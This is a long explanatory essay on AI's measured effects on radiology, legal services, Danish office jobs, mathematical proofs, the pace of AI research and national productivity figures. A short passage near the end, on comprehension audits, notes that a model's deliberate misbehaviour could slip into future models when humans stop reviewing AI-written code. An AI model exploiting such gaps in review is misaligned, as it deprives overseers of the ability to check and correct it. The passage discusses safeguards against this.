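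A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36 percent of their time reading images and the rest on tasks such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. By Amdahl's law, software that read every image instantly would make such a radiologist 1.56 times as fast. A reader of Mousa's essay objected that many radiologists now work from home and do little but read. The same software would make someone who reads for 80 percent of the day five times as fast, so the 2012 average may badly understate how exposed some radiologists are to automation.

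Most of the approved tools, however, look for only one condition in one type of scan. About 60 percent deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of scans. The tools' accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on images from a new hospital. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can even slow radiologists down, because somebody has to check everything the tools flag.

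Hospitals may also adopt a tool that doesn't help patients. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying extra for computer-aided reading of mammograms in 2001, and by 2010 radiologists used it for about 74 percent of mammograms. In a study of 430,000 mammograms, clinics with the software did 20 percent more biopsies but did not detect more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

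Liability would keep radiologists at work even if the software were excellent. The FDA approves most tools only as aids to a doctor, who must still read the scan and sign the report, however accurate the software is. Software that works alone has to meet a much higher standard, and malpractice insurers often refuse to cover its diagnoses. IDx-DR, one of the few tools approved to work alone, screens for diabetic eye disease, and its maker carries insurance and promises to compensate clinics for the software's errors. Insurers could change their terms if enough autonomous tools build up good safety records, but that takes years.

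Demand for scans has also grown. In the early 2000s, hospitals replaced film with digital images, and one Vancouver hospital's radiologists became 27 percent more productive with X-rays and 98 percent more productive with CT scans. Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs. From 2000 to 2008, the number of images per insured American rose by 60 percent, partly because doctors who got results sooner ordered more. That growth would keep the same number of radiologists busy even if each became 60 percent faster.

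Radiology also depends on the technologists who take the scans. Patrick O'Donnell and Mike Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, cite an estimate that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 radiologic technologists, roughly 600 fewer than a region of its size would normally have. Both work on programmes that train technologists, so they have an interest in the shortage. Where technologists are the binding constraint, faster reading brings results sooner but doesn't increase the number of scans.

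Hinton was wrong about the five years. But the employment records don't show that AI made radiologists more valuable, since an ageing population would have needed more scans anyway. A shortage of radiologists can also hide AI's effect on jobs. Hospitals buy AI to add capacity rather than to replace radiologists, according to a vendor's report described in Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026). If a hospital has ten posts and only eight radiologists, software that does the work of two fills the gap without putting anyone out of work, but software that did the work of four would leave two of them without jobs. National figures may also miss changes in the work. New "AI-native" practices claim to make radiologists more efficient, according to Delaware Public Media's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026).

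### Why cheaper drafting may not make law cheaper

In a lawsuit, one side's gain in productivity can cancel the other's. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) distinguishes the outputs of legal work, such as briefs and contracts, from the outcomes clients want, such as a favourable settlement. Outcomes often depend on being better than the opponent, so when drafting becomes cheaper, both sides may draft more.

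Suppose, as in a standard economic model of contests, that each side's chance of winning a $100,000 dispute equals its share of all the pages filed. If a page costs $100, each side does best by filing 250 pages, which costs $25,000. If AI cuts the cost to $10 a page, each side files 2,500 pages and still spends $25,000. Each still has an even chance of winning, but the judge has 5,000 pages to read instead of 500.

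The model exaggerates, because facts and law matter in real cases, but it shows how clients could keep the saving. If the court limited each side to 250 pages, each would spend $2,500. Curl and colleagues note that courts often limit the length of filings, and that some legal work, such as estate planning, has no opponent.

Curl and colleagues' main precedent is discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Digital search made documents easier to review, but there were also far more of them, and lawyers could raise an opponent's costs by asking for more. Large companies reported that their litigation costs in big cases rose from an average of $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of digitisation from this evidence. Merger agreements also grew from 35 to 88 pages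 between 1996 and 2016, though one scholar they cite thinks the extra pages deal with real new risks.

Rules on who may give legal advice are another obstacle. More than 70 percent of Americans sued over a debt lose because they never answer the lawsuit, although in New York they can respond by ticking boxes on a form. A nonprofit called Upsolve trained volunteers to help people with the form and asked a court to rule that this was legal. It won at first, but an appeals court overturned the decision. Companies that offer AI legal advice face the same uncertainty.

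### More people in court without a lawyer

People can still ask a chatbot for help, and many seem to be doing so. For two decades, about 11 percent of federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners, involved a party without a lawyer. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that the share had reached 16.8 percent in fiscal year 2025. The counts below come from *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) and cover 89 federal districts. The 2019 figures are calculated from the paper's percentages.

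| Fiscal year | Cases with a self-represented party | Other cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 25,500 | about 211,600 | about 237,000 |
| 2022 | 22,234 | 169,308 | 191,542 |
| 2025 | 41,377 | 205,232 | 246,609 |

The increase since 2022 looks large because 2022 was a low year. The total number of cases in 2025 was only about 4 percent above 2019, but the number of self-represented cases was 62 percent higher.

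AI is a plausible cause of the shift. Self-representation rose most where a plaintiff has to write a complaint, as in civil rights cases, where it went from 26 to 38 percent. In California's small claims courts, where the complaint is a one-page form, filings didn't rise. Zhang and colleagues also compared each district's ordinary cases with its prisoners' petitions and found that self-representation rose 6.6 percentage points more in the ordinary cases. But about 90 percent of prisoners' petitions already involved someone without a lawyer, so that share had little room to grow, which weakens the comparison.

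Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points to other causes of the rise in self-represented suits, including growing household debt and the federal government's retreat from enforcing consumer and civil rights law in 2025, the year of the biggest jump. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, flagged 13.9 percent of recent self-written complaints in two large categories as probably drafted with AI. About a third of self-represented suits would not have been filed at the old rate, so if that 13.9 percent is accurate, AI drafting explains less than half of the rise. But detectors miss a lot of AI text, and a chatbot can persuade somebody to sue without writing the complaint.

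Greater access to court has not clearly meant more success for people without lawyers. Cohen-Sasson found no improvement in win rates, and judges were more likely to dismiss the AI-flagged complaints. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Levy says people without lawyers still very rarely win. Georgetown Law replies that, in Shah and Levy's own data, these litigants now lose somewhat less often and settle somewhat more often.

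The courts' workload has grown. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases together were generating 158 percent more docket entries (recorded filings, orders and hearings) in their first 180 days than before AI. The number of such cases had risen by roughly 80 percent, so the average case also produced perhaps 40 percent more entries. The Decoder's *AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare* describes a man who used ChatGPT and Claude to file a new complaint with 50 additional documents after his suit had failed. Court staff had to process each document before Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed the case again.

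Only Congress can add federal judges, and it has added few in decades. Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases were not ending faster, so more of them are open at once. This is good evidence of a heavier load, but weaker evidence that people wait longer for a decision.

Paying clients have not seen prices fall either. Zhang and colleagues report that revenue at the largest US law firms rose 13 percent in 2025, while the hours they billed hardly changed. Cheaper firms gained more work. One explanation is that clients moved routine work to those firms and left the expensive ones with cases where price mattered less, but clients were already doing this before AI. The share of privately employed lawyers working outside law firms rose only from 28.7 percent in 2019 to 29.0 percent in 2024, so companies haven't brought much more legal work in-house either.

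### Office workers in Denmark

Judges and insurers don't constrain most office work, so time savings should reach pay or employment more easily. The best test comes from Denmark, where Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in late 2023 and again in late 2024, in 11 occupations that AI chatbots could help, including accounting, software development and teaching. They then linked the answers to government records of each person's monthly pay and hours.

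Chatbot users earned more than similar colleagues who didn't use them, by about 9 percent where employers encouraged the tools. Employment records show that this gap existed before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and hardly changed afterwards. A simple survey would have made it look like an effect of AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) rules out an average effect of chatbots on pay or hours of more than 2 percent by December 2024. Even people who used chatbots every day, or said they saved more than an hour a day, had no measurable gain in pay.

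One reason is that most people saved little time. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average saving at 2.8 percent of working hours, about one hour in a 37-hour week, in an earlier version of their paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. They estimate that only 3 to 7 percent of workers' productivity gains turned into higher pay. If 5 percent did, a saving of 2.8 percent would raise earnings by 0.14 percent, which is far too small to detect. So the pay records can rule out a large raise, but they can't show whether workers produced a few percent more.

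The researchers asked users what they did with the saved time and allowed more than one answer. Eighty-five percent said they spent it on other tasks, about 30 percent spent more time on the same tasks, and fewer than 10 percent took more breaks or leisure. That fits the focus mechanism in Gans and Goldfarb's model, but the survey doesn't show whether the other tasks were worth much.

Some of the time went on work that AI had created. Between 8 and 18 percent of users had taken on new tasks, depending on how actively their employer promoted chatbots. About 35 percent of these new AI-related tasks involved checking AI output or complying with rules on its use, and 26 percent involved fitting AI into the workplace. As in the courts, AI saved time for some people and made work for others. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot still had extra work because of them, mostly from monitoring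 and responding to students' use of AI.

Employment barely changed at the firms that promoted chatbots. Young people's share of jobs in exposed occupations has fallen in Denmark, as it has in the United States, but it fell no faster at those firms. Even the largest effect consistent with the Danish data would explain only 0.14 percentage points of the 0.6-point decline. This comparison would miss a firm that was not yet using AI but had stopped hiring graduates because it expected AI to replace them.

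The records also leave out much of what might change first, such as the quality of work, and they don't show whether a salaried employee finishes early. Humlum and Vestergaard had company revenue data only up to 2022, so they couldn't check whether firms that promoted chatbots sold more. Their comparison of users with non-users would also miss any change that affected both equally, though 99.5 percent of non-users said AI had not affected their pay.

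Chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation since 2022, and those who did had earnings growth 12 percentage points higher than other employed Danes. People who change jobs often get a raise, so AI may not have caused the faster growth.

American evidence is more mixed. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, compared occupations by exposure to AI and found that earnings rose in the highly exposed ones after ChatGPT's release. Because their comparison covers everyone in an occupation, it could include gains that the Danish method misses, but also pay rises that had other causes. A 2026 survey of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, which Humlum and Vestergaard cite, is closer to the Danish result. Most firms had adopted generative AI but saw little effect on employment or revenue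 per worker.

### Are these records out of date?

The Danish records end in December 2024, before agents came into wide use, so people who expect large effects have good reason to give the records less weight. A worker can fill an hour saved each week with other tasks without the employer noticing. If an agent saved two days a week, the employer would have to decide whether to take on more work, cut hours or employ fewer people, and any of these choices would eventually show up in employment records.

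Software firms adopted agents first. Chen and Stratton measured coding gains at these firms that were much larger than the average saving Danish office workers reported, but most of the gain disappeared before the work was finished.

The objection is weaker in law and radiology. The court data run into 2025 and 2026, and the growth in filings came with the newer tools. In an October 2026 test of legal work, the best model fully completed only about a quarter of the tasks, so agents may yet do much more for lawyers and their clients. But better agents won't add federal judges or change who is liable for a missed tumour.

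## What AI has changed in mathematics and in AI research

A famous problem in mathematics is settled as soon as somebody finds a correct proof, because mathematicians don't need a judge's time or an insurer's permission. In 2026 AI found several proofs that people had sought for decades.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow can break down by reaching infinite speed. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). That is about a hundred years of work for one agent.

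On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The question is whether every bounded linear operator (a well-behaved transformation) on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some smaller part of the space into itself. The paper constructs one that does not (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026, *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*). A specialist can read the paper in a day or two, but for decades nobody could find the argument. Finding it was the binding constraint, and the problem was settled once AI eased that constraint.

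### Searching with a perfect test

Drug companies also learned to try far more candidates but gained little from it, probably because their laboratory tests poorly predict what happens in patients. Mathematicians have a much better test in the proof checker, a program that verifies every logical step of a proof written in a formal language. A wrong proof practically never passes.

Suppose each attempt at a proof has one chance in 5,000 of being right. Ten thousand attempts will contain two correct proofs on average, and at least one 86 percent of the time. Without a checker, a mathematician might have to read thousands of wrong arguments to find a right one. A checker can reject the wrong ones automatically, so people only need to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, and the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

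People may still have supplied part of the idea for the Navier–Stokes proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force. Terence Tao (2026) discusses it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* If Buckmaster is right about what happened in September, the scarce input was partly the labour of working an idea out in full. Companies announce the problems their agents solve and rarely list the ones they don't, so we can't tell from these cases how often such a search succeeds.

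### More papers than people can judge

Mathematicians already agree that famous problems are important. For most papers, somebody has to decide whether the result is interesting and new and what it explains, and a proof checker can't help with any of that.

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science, a field whose papers consist largely of proofs. Its last two editions drew about 800 submissions each. In November 2026, the public list for the 2027 edition had 1,665. If each paper gets three reviews, the number of reviews needed has grown from about 2,400 to almost 5,000.

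*STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) warned that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may now submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and an author must explain each one in a video. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. Submissions doubled despite the limit, though the count doesn't show how many of the new papers were good.

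Good papers are part of the problem too. In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, Feige (2026) says that papers done almost entirely by AI, and as good as those at major conferences, are becoming more frequent. Feige also expects AI to make reviewing faster and better. The previous edition of STOC had already offered authors an optional automated review of their papers. Automated review could ease the shortage of reviewers' time, as it did at the software company that doubled its pull requests. But it can't show a hiring committee whether a candidate understands the work. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) describes a proposal by theory faculty that committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward and test how well the candidate understands them.

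So the effect of AI on mathematics depends on which outcome one chooses to measure. The number of famous problems solved has risen, but it is harder to tell whether mathematicians understand more. That understanding matters most if people will still pose and attack the next problems. It doesn't matter to an engineer who only needs to know that a theorem is true.

Other sciences are further from having a perfect test. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of its researchers and engineers, calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the new bottleneck in science. A biologist with a thousand plausible hypotheses still has to run experiments to find out which are true.

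### Two companies report different results

AI researchers can test a new training method without waiting for patients or judges, but the test uses expensive computing power. They are also the heaviest users of the tools they build, so any large effect of AI on research should appear early in their field.

At Google, AI wrote 25 percent of new code in October 2024, 50 percent a year later and 75 percent after that, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Google also finished one complex code migration six times faster than it could have a year earlier. Yet in October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that the company's internal index of capability rose steadily and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of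 code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

A few weeks later, METR reached a different conclusion about Anthropic after its staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

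The doubling surprised some experts. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

### What could reconcile the two findings

Part of the gap may come from how the speed-ups were measured. METR's main estimate is 1.9 times, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses of the same data give 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. DeepMind used its own index, so the two companies' true rates could be closer than "no speed-up" and "twice as fast" suggest.

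Both indices also leave out a lot. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's evidence involves tasks with clear answers. The research group Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability had accelerated since 2024, but warned that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. A checker can't help with those tasks, in mathematics or in other fields.

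A steady trend can also hide a large contribution from AI. Research tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas, so a company may need more effort every year to keep its pace. If AI supplied that extra effort, progress would look steady even though it would have slowed without AI. That would reconcile DeepMind's October report with what its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). But an executive's remark about the company's own products is weaker evidence than a measured trend, and Kavukcuoglu may have been describing gains too recent for the October report.

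The companies may also have automated different amounts of the work. Anthropic reported that by August its model Claude was leading 26 percent of the company's research and development, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised. If people at DeepMind still steer nearly every change, their time may be the binding constraint there, as reviewers' time was at software firms. This is only a plausible reading, though, because the two percentages measure different things.

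### How much faster would the researchers have to be?

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger gain in researchers' productivity, which Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of the training methods. If each had contributed half of past progress and only the methods sped up, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

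Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 1, progress is proportional to the square root of labour when computing power stays the same. Doubling or tripling progress would then require labour to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises the requirement to about ten times, because faster research also uses up easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that their labour has become about twelve times as productive, though such estimates can be badly wrong, as METR's first trial showed.

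Thomas Kwa, also of METR, tried to infer the gain in research from the eightfold rise in code output that Anthropic had reported. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and each unit of research needed code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, the amount of code could at most double, because the researcher would run out of time for the other work. An eightfold rise therefore rules out fixed proportions, provided that the new code is as useful as the old. If σ is 1, research output would rise by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

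That condition is doubtful. On GitHub, far more code led to only slightly more releases. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions. The calculation also covers only coding, but AI may help with other parts of research.

### Does computing power for experiments hold research back?

If AI supplies the labour, computing power could become the binding constraint. How soon this happens depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power. The table uses the weak-link formula with equal weights on the two inputs and shows how many times faster research would go if computing power stayed the same.

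| σ | Ten times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | no limit |

The highest value comes from the best-known attempt to measure σ, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and estimated σ by comparing how much computing power each company used per researcher with the relative price of the two. Their basic model gives 2.58, which would make computing power and researchers good substitutes. A second model, which counts only experiments near the scale of the largest current models, gives −0.10. σ cannot be negative, so the sensible reading is that it is close to zero and labour can barely replace computing power.

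The same history can support both a high and a low estimate of σ, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to salaries, and companies use a hundred times as much of it per researcher. Use has risen by the square of the price change, so σ is 2. But suppose the largest models also need a hundred times as much computing power as before. Each full-scale experiment then costs ten times as much relative to a salary, yet each researcher still runs the same number of them, so σ is 0.

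The first estimate is therefore closer to the truth if researchers can learn what they need from small tests, and the second is closer if they have to test ideas at full scale. Data from four companies over eleven years give little basis for choosing between them. The estimates also come from a time when people did nearly all the research, so they may not hold when labour is ten times as plentiful.

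METR's finding looks like better evidence, because it comes from a company where labour has recently become much more productive. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling from extra labour alone rules out the strong version of the bottleneck view, which he has seen economists endorse. The table supports him. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, even unlimited labour can only double the rate at which methods improve, and at 0.25 it falls far short. (A larger weight on labour would raise these ceilings.)

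But Davidson's argument requires that computing power for experiments did not also start growing faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks it probably did. A researcher with ten times as many ideas can use more computing power, so a company has good reason to supply it. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times experimental computing power to the power 0.45. If both inputs triple, progress triples, and AI accounts for only 55 percent of that part of the acceleration. Since METR's figure for that part is 80 percent, AI accounts for 44 percent of the total.

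The dispute also affects how much faster the researchers must be. By Cotra's formula, tripling the rate at which methods improve takes about nine times the labour if experimental computing power stays fixed. If computing power also triples, it takes only three times the labour, whatever the value of σ. METR's finding would then be consistent with even a hard bottleneck.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train the models does not explain the acceleration. That conclusion doesn't cover the computing power Anthropic devoted to experiments, and the amount is not public. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including, according to Mowshowitz, the analysis of bottlenecks. METR saw no obvious bottleneck over the next year. This could mean that computing power doesn't constrain research much, or that Anthropic expects to add more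 of it.

Tadepalli's estimate gives AI too little credit if Anthropic could not expand its experiments as fast as its researchers' productivity grew. Expanding them that fast may have been difficult, because chips take time to obtain, and any that a company moves to experiments are no longer training models or serving customers.

The strongest argument that computing power will become a bottleneck is that some methods work only at large scale, so researchers can't discover them in small experiments. Extra labour doesn't shorten a training run that tests the effect of scale. But much of researchers' work reduces the computing power they need. They write faster code, stop failing runs early, and choose experiments that settle more questions. If AI gets better at these tasks, labour can replace some of the computing power that looked essential. This argument is persuasive for the gains so far,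 but becomes less so as there is less waste left to remove. Davidson, who expects AI to automate its own research soon, still considers it plausible that computing power will become a constraint later.

### What the data on pretraining loss add

This evidence depends heavily on one company and one index of capability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI released in November, offers a different kind. It reports the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of the company's own code. Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and the model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Because the code stays the same, the measure does not become obsolete the way benchmarks do when models solve most of their questions.

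Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these losses, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power, would have suggested a slowdown. So a second company's data also show a sudden acceleration, on a measure unrelated to Anthropic's index.

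The data don't show what caused the jump. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a rival explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The jump could therefore have come from OpenAI applying a backlog of human ideas while also using spare computing power. If so, the improvement should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas it should continue if AI is doing the work. The steep part of the line covers less than a year, which is too short to tell.

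Loss also measures the output of one step, not the overall outcome. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write working code. According to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

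Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while two broad indices of capability did not. METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so better prediction need not carry over fully into better results. If the gap is real, gains in one stage of AI research also don't carry over fully to later stages, and a sevenfold acceleration in one stage is a poor guide to the acceleration of the whole.

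### When people no longer follow the research

AI companies may be able to avoid STOC's shortage of human judgement by requiring less of it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. Researchers elsewhere say they have stopped reading the code. One OpenAI employee said people were still reading it about one generation of models ago. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code rose while human review comments per line fell.

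This keeps research moving, but makes it more likely that a mistake, or deliberate misbehaviour by a model, will pass unnoticed into the next generation of models. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of research to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, work on it would stop until they could. This resembles STOC's videos, but with a stronger penalty. The audits would deliberately make human understanding a binding constraint, and how much they slowed research would depend on how far the researchers' understanding had already fallen behind.

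## National productivity statistics and growth forecasts

Faster AI research matters to most people only if it eventually raises the output of the whole economy. National statistics measure that output, and they already cover computers, an earlier technology that improved very quickly. Yet computers' share of business income has shrunk since 2000, so by Hulten's rule, which weights an improvement by that share, each improvement now adds less to output. A 10 percent improvement in computing added about 0.43 percent to business output in 2000 and would add 0.30 percent now. If computers had only got better at the tasks they already did, their contribution to growth would have kept shrinking.

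### How much past growth came from automation

Economists use growth accounting to divide past growth among its sources. One source, total factor productivity, grew by an average of 1.2 percent a year in American business from 1950 to 2023. Jones and Tonetti divide this productivity growth into machines getting better at their tasks, people getting better at theirs, and other improvements such as higher quality.

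By Jones and Tonetti's measure, the productivity of labour grew by 2.3 percent a year. Automation causes some of this growth, because workers concentrate on fewer tasks when machines take over the others. They estimate that machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. At σ = 0.3, the model multiplies that rate by 1.43, so concentration alone accounts for 2.4 points, slightly more than the whole increase. This leaves no growth to attribute to people getting better at particular tasks. Jones and Tonetti find this believable, since a college graduate without a computer probably writes essays about as well now as in 1950. Machines earned only 35 percent of income, so to produce all the TFP growth they must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

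Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving at that pace but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. Spending on the tasks machines already did would have shrunk as those tasks got cheaper. By 2023 the share of national income going to machines would have been almost zero, instead of 42 percent, and their rapid improvement would have added almost nothing to growth. At least 87 percent of TFP growth since 1950 would not have happened.

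| US private business, 1950–2023 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improved than people, points a year (at least) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| TFP growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 (at least) | 57% | 87% | 134% | not reported |

A loss above 100 percent means that productivity would have fallen. A lower σ makes automation look less important, which seems odd in a theory about bottlenecks. This happens because concentrating workers on fewer tasks then explains less of the growth in labour productivity, so more of that growth is attributed to people getting better at their work.

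The last column is the more serious problem because no agency records which tasks machines have taken over. Jones and Tonetti instead had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how automated each one was in each decade. The resulting estimates put the automated share of business tasks at about a third in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If the true pace was half that, the gap between machines and people almost vanishes, and the calculation no longer shows that automation mattered much. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimate the "weak link" in their results. In that version, freezing automation removed essentially all growth, but by March the figure had fallen to 87 percent.

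The 87 percent also depends on what counts as automation's contribution. By one definition automation contributed zero, because the switch to a machine adds nothing to output by itself. Jones and Tonetti compare this with asking how much growth new firms cause. The answer is nearly all of it if every company founded since 1900 counts as new, but very little if Apple counts as new only in its first year. Their frozen economy also assumes that inventors would have carried on as before, although inventors who could not automate anything new would probably have worked on something else. So the result is good evidence that the spread of machines to new tasks mattered a lot, but an imprecise estimate of how much.

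### What the official figures show so far

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December 2026, reported that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020 and revised up from a preliminary 3.6 percent. Over the whole year, output per hour rose 2.4 percent, compared with 2.1 percent in the bureau's earlier *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

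| Period | Growth in output per hour, percent a year |
|---|---|
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5 |
| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.3 |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 |
| Since 1947 | 2.2 |

Productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the decade before, but growth in the latest year was almost the same as the average since 2019, so there is little sign of a further speed-up as AI spread. Output per hour rose by 5.0 percent over the year at nonfinancial corporations but fell by 0.1 percent in manufacturing. Workers' share of output fell to 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Automation would lower that share, but it had been falling for decades before AI.

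These figures measure output per hour, which also rises when firms give each worker more equipment or run people and machines harder. Firms are now building data centres quickly, so output per hour could grow faster without any gain in TFP. *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026) cites a San Francisco Fed measure that removes the effect of running people and machines harder. That measure grew only 0.2 percent over the year to late 2025, before the recent pickup.

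Federal Reserve staff economists reached a similar view with data up to about June. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far and that the recent improvement probably has causes older than generative AI. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, but Carollo and colleagues expect large and lasting effects in time.

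People use AI for so little of their work that we should expect only a small effect on productivity. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, estimate that by mid-2026 AI could affect about 14 percent of the work people do, and that people used it for about a tenth of that. If it raised productivity by 35 to 57 percent where they used it, and labour earns 60 percent of income, AI would have raised TFP by 0.25 to 0.4 percent. The bureau's revision to a single quarter changed the level of output per hour by a similar amount, about 0.3 percent. So we can rule out a boom from the national figures, but we can't yet tell a small effect from none.

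### Could unmeasured investment hide the gains?

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named the "productivity J-curve", one reason statistics might miss the early gains from a new technology. Firms have to retrain staff and redesign their work, as factory owners did for electric motors. Statisticians count the hours employees spend on this, but mostly don't count the new way of working as something the firm has produced.

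Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year, and it moves 5 of them off production to redesign the work around AI. Statisticians record 95 units from 100 workers, a 5 percent fall in productivity. A few years later, the new design raises output to 115 units with the same staff. Measured productivity rises 21 percent from that low, although output is only 15 percent higher than before the redesign. Plotted over time, measured productivity falls and then climbs above its starting level, forming a J shape.

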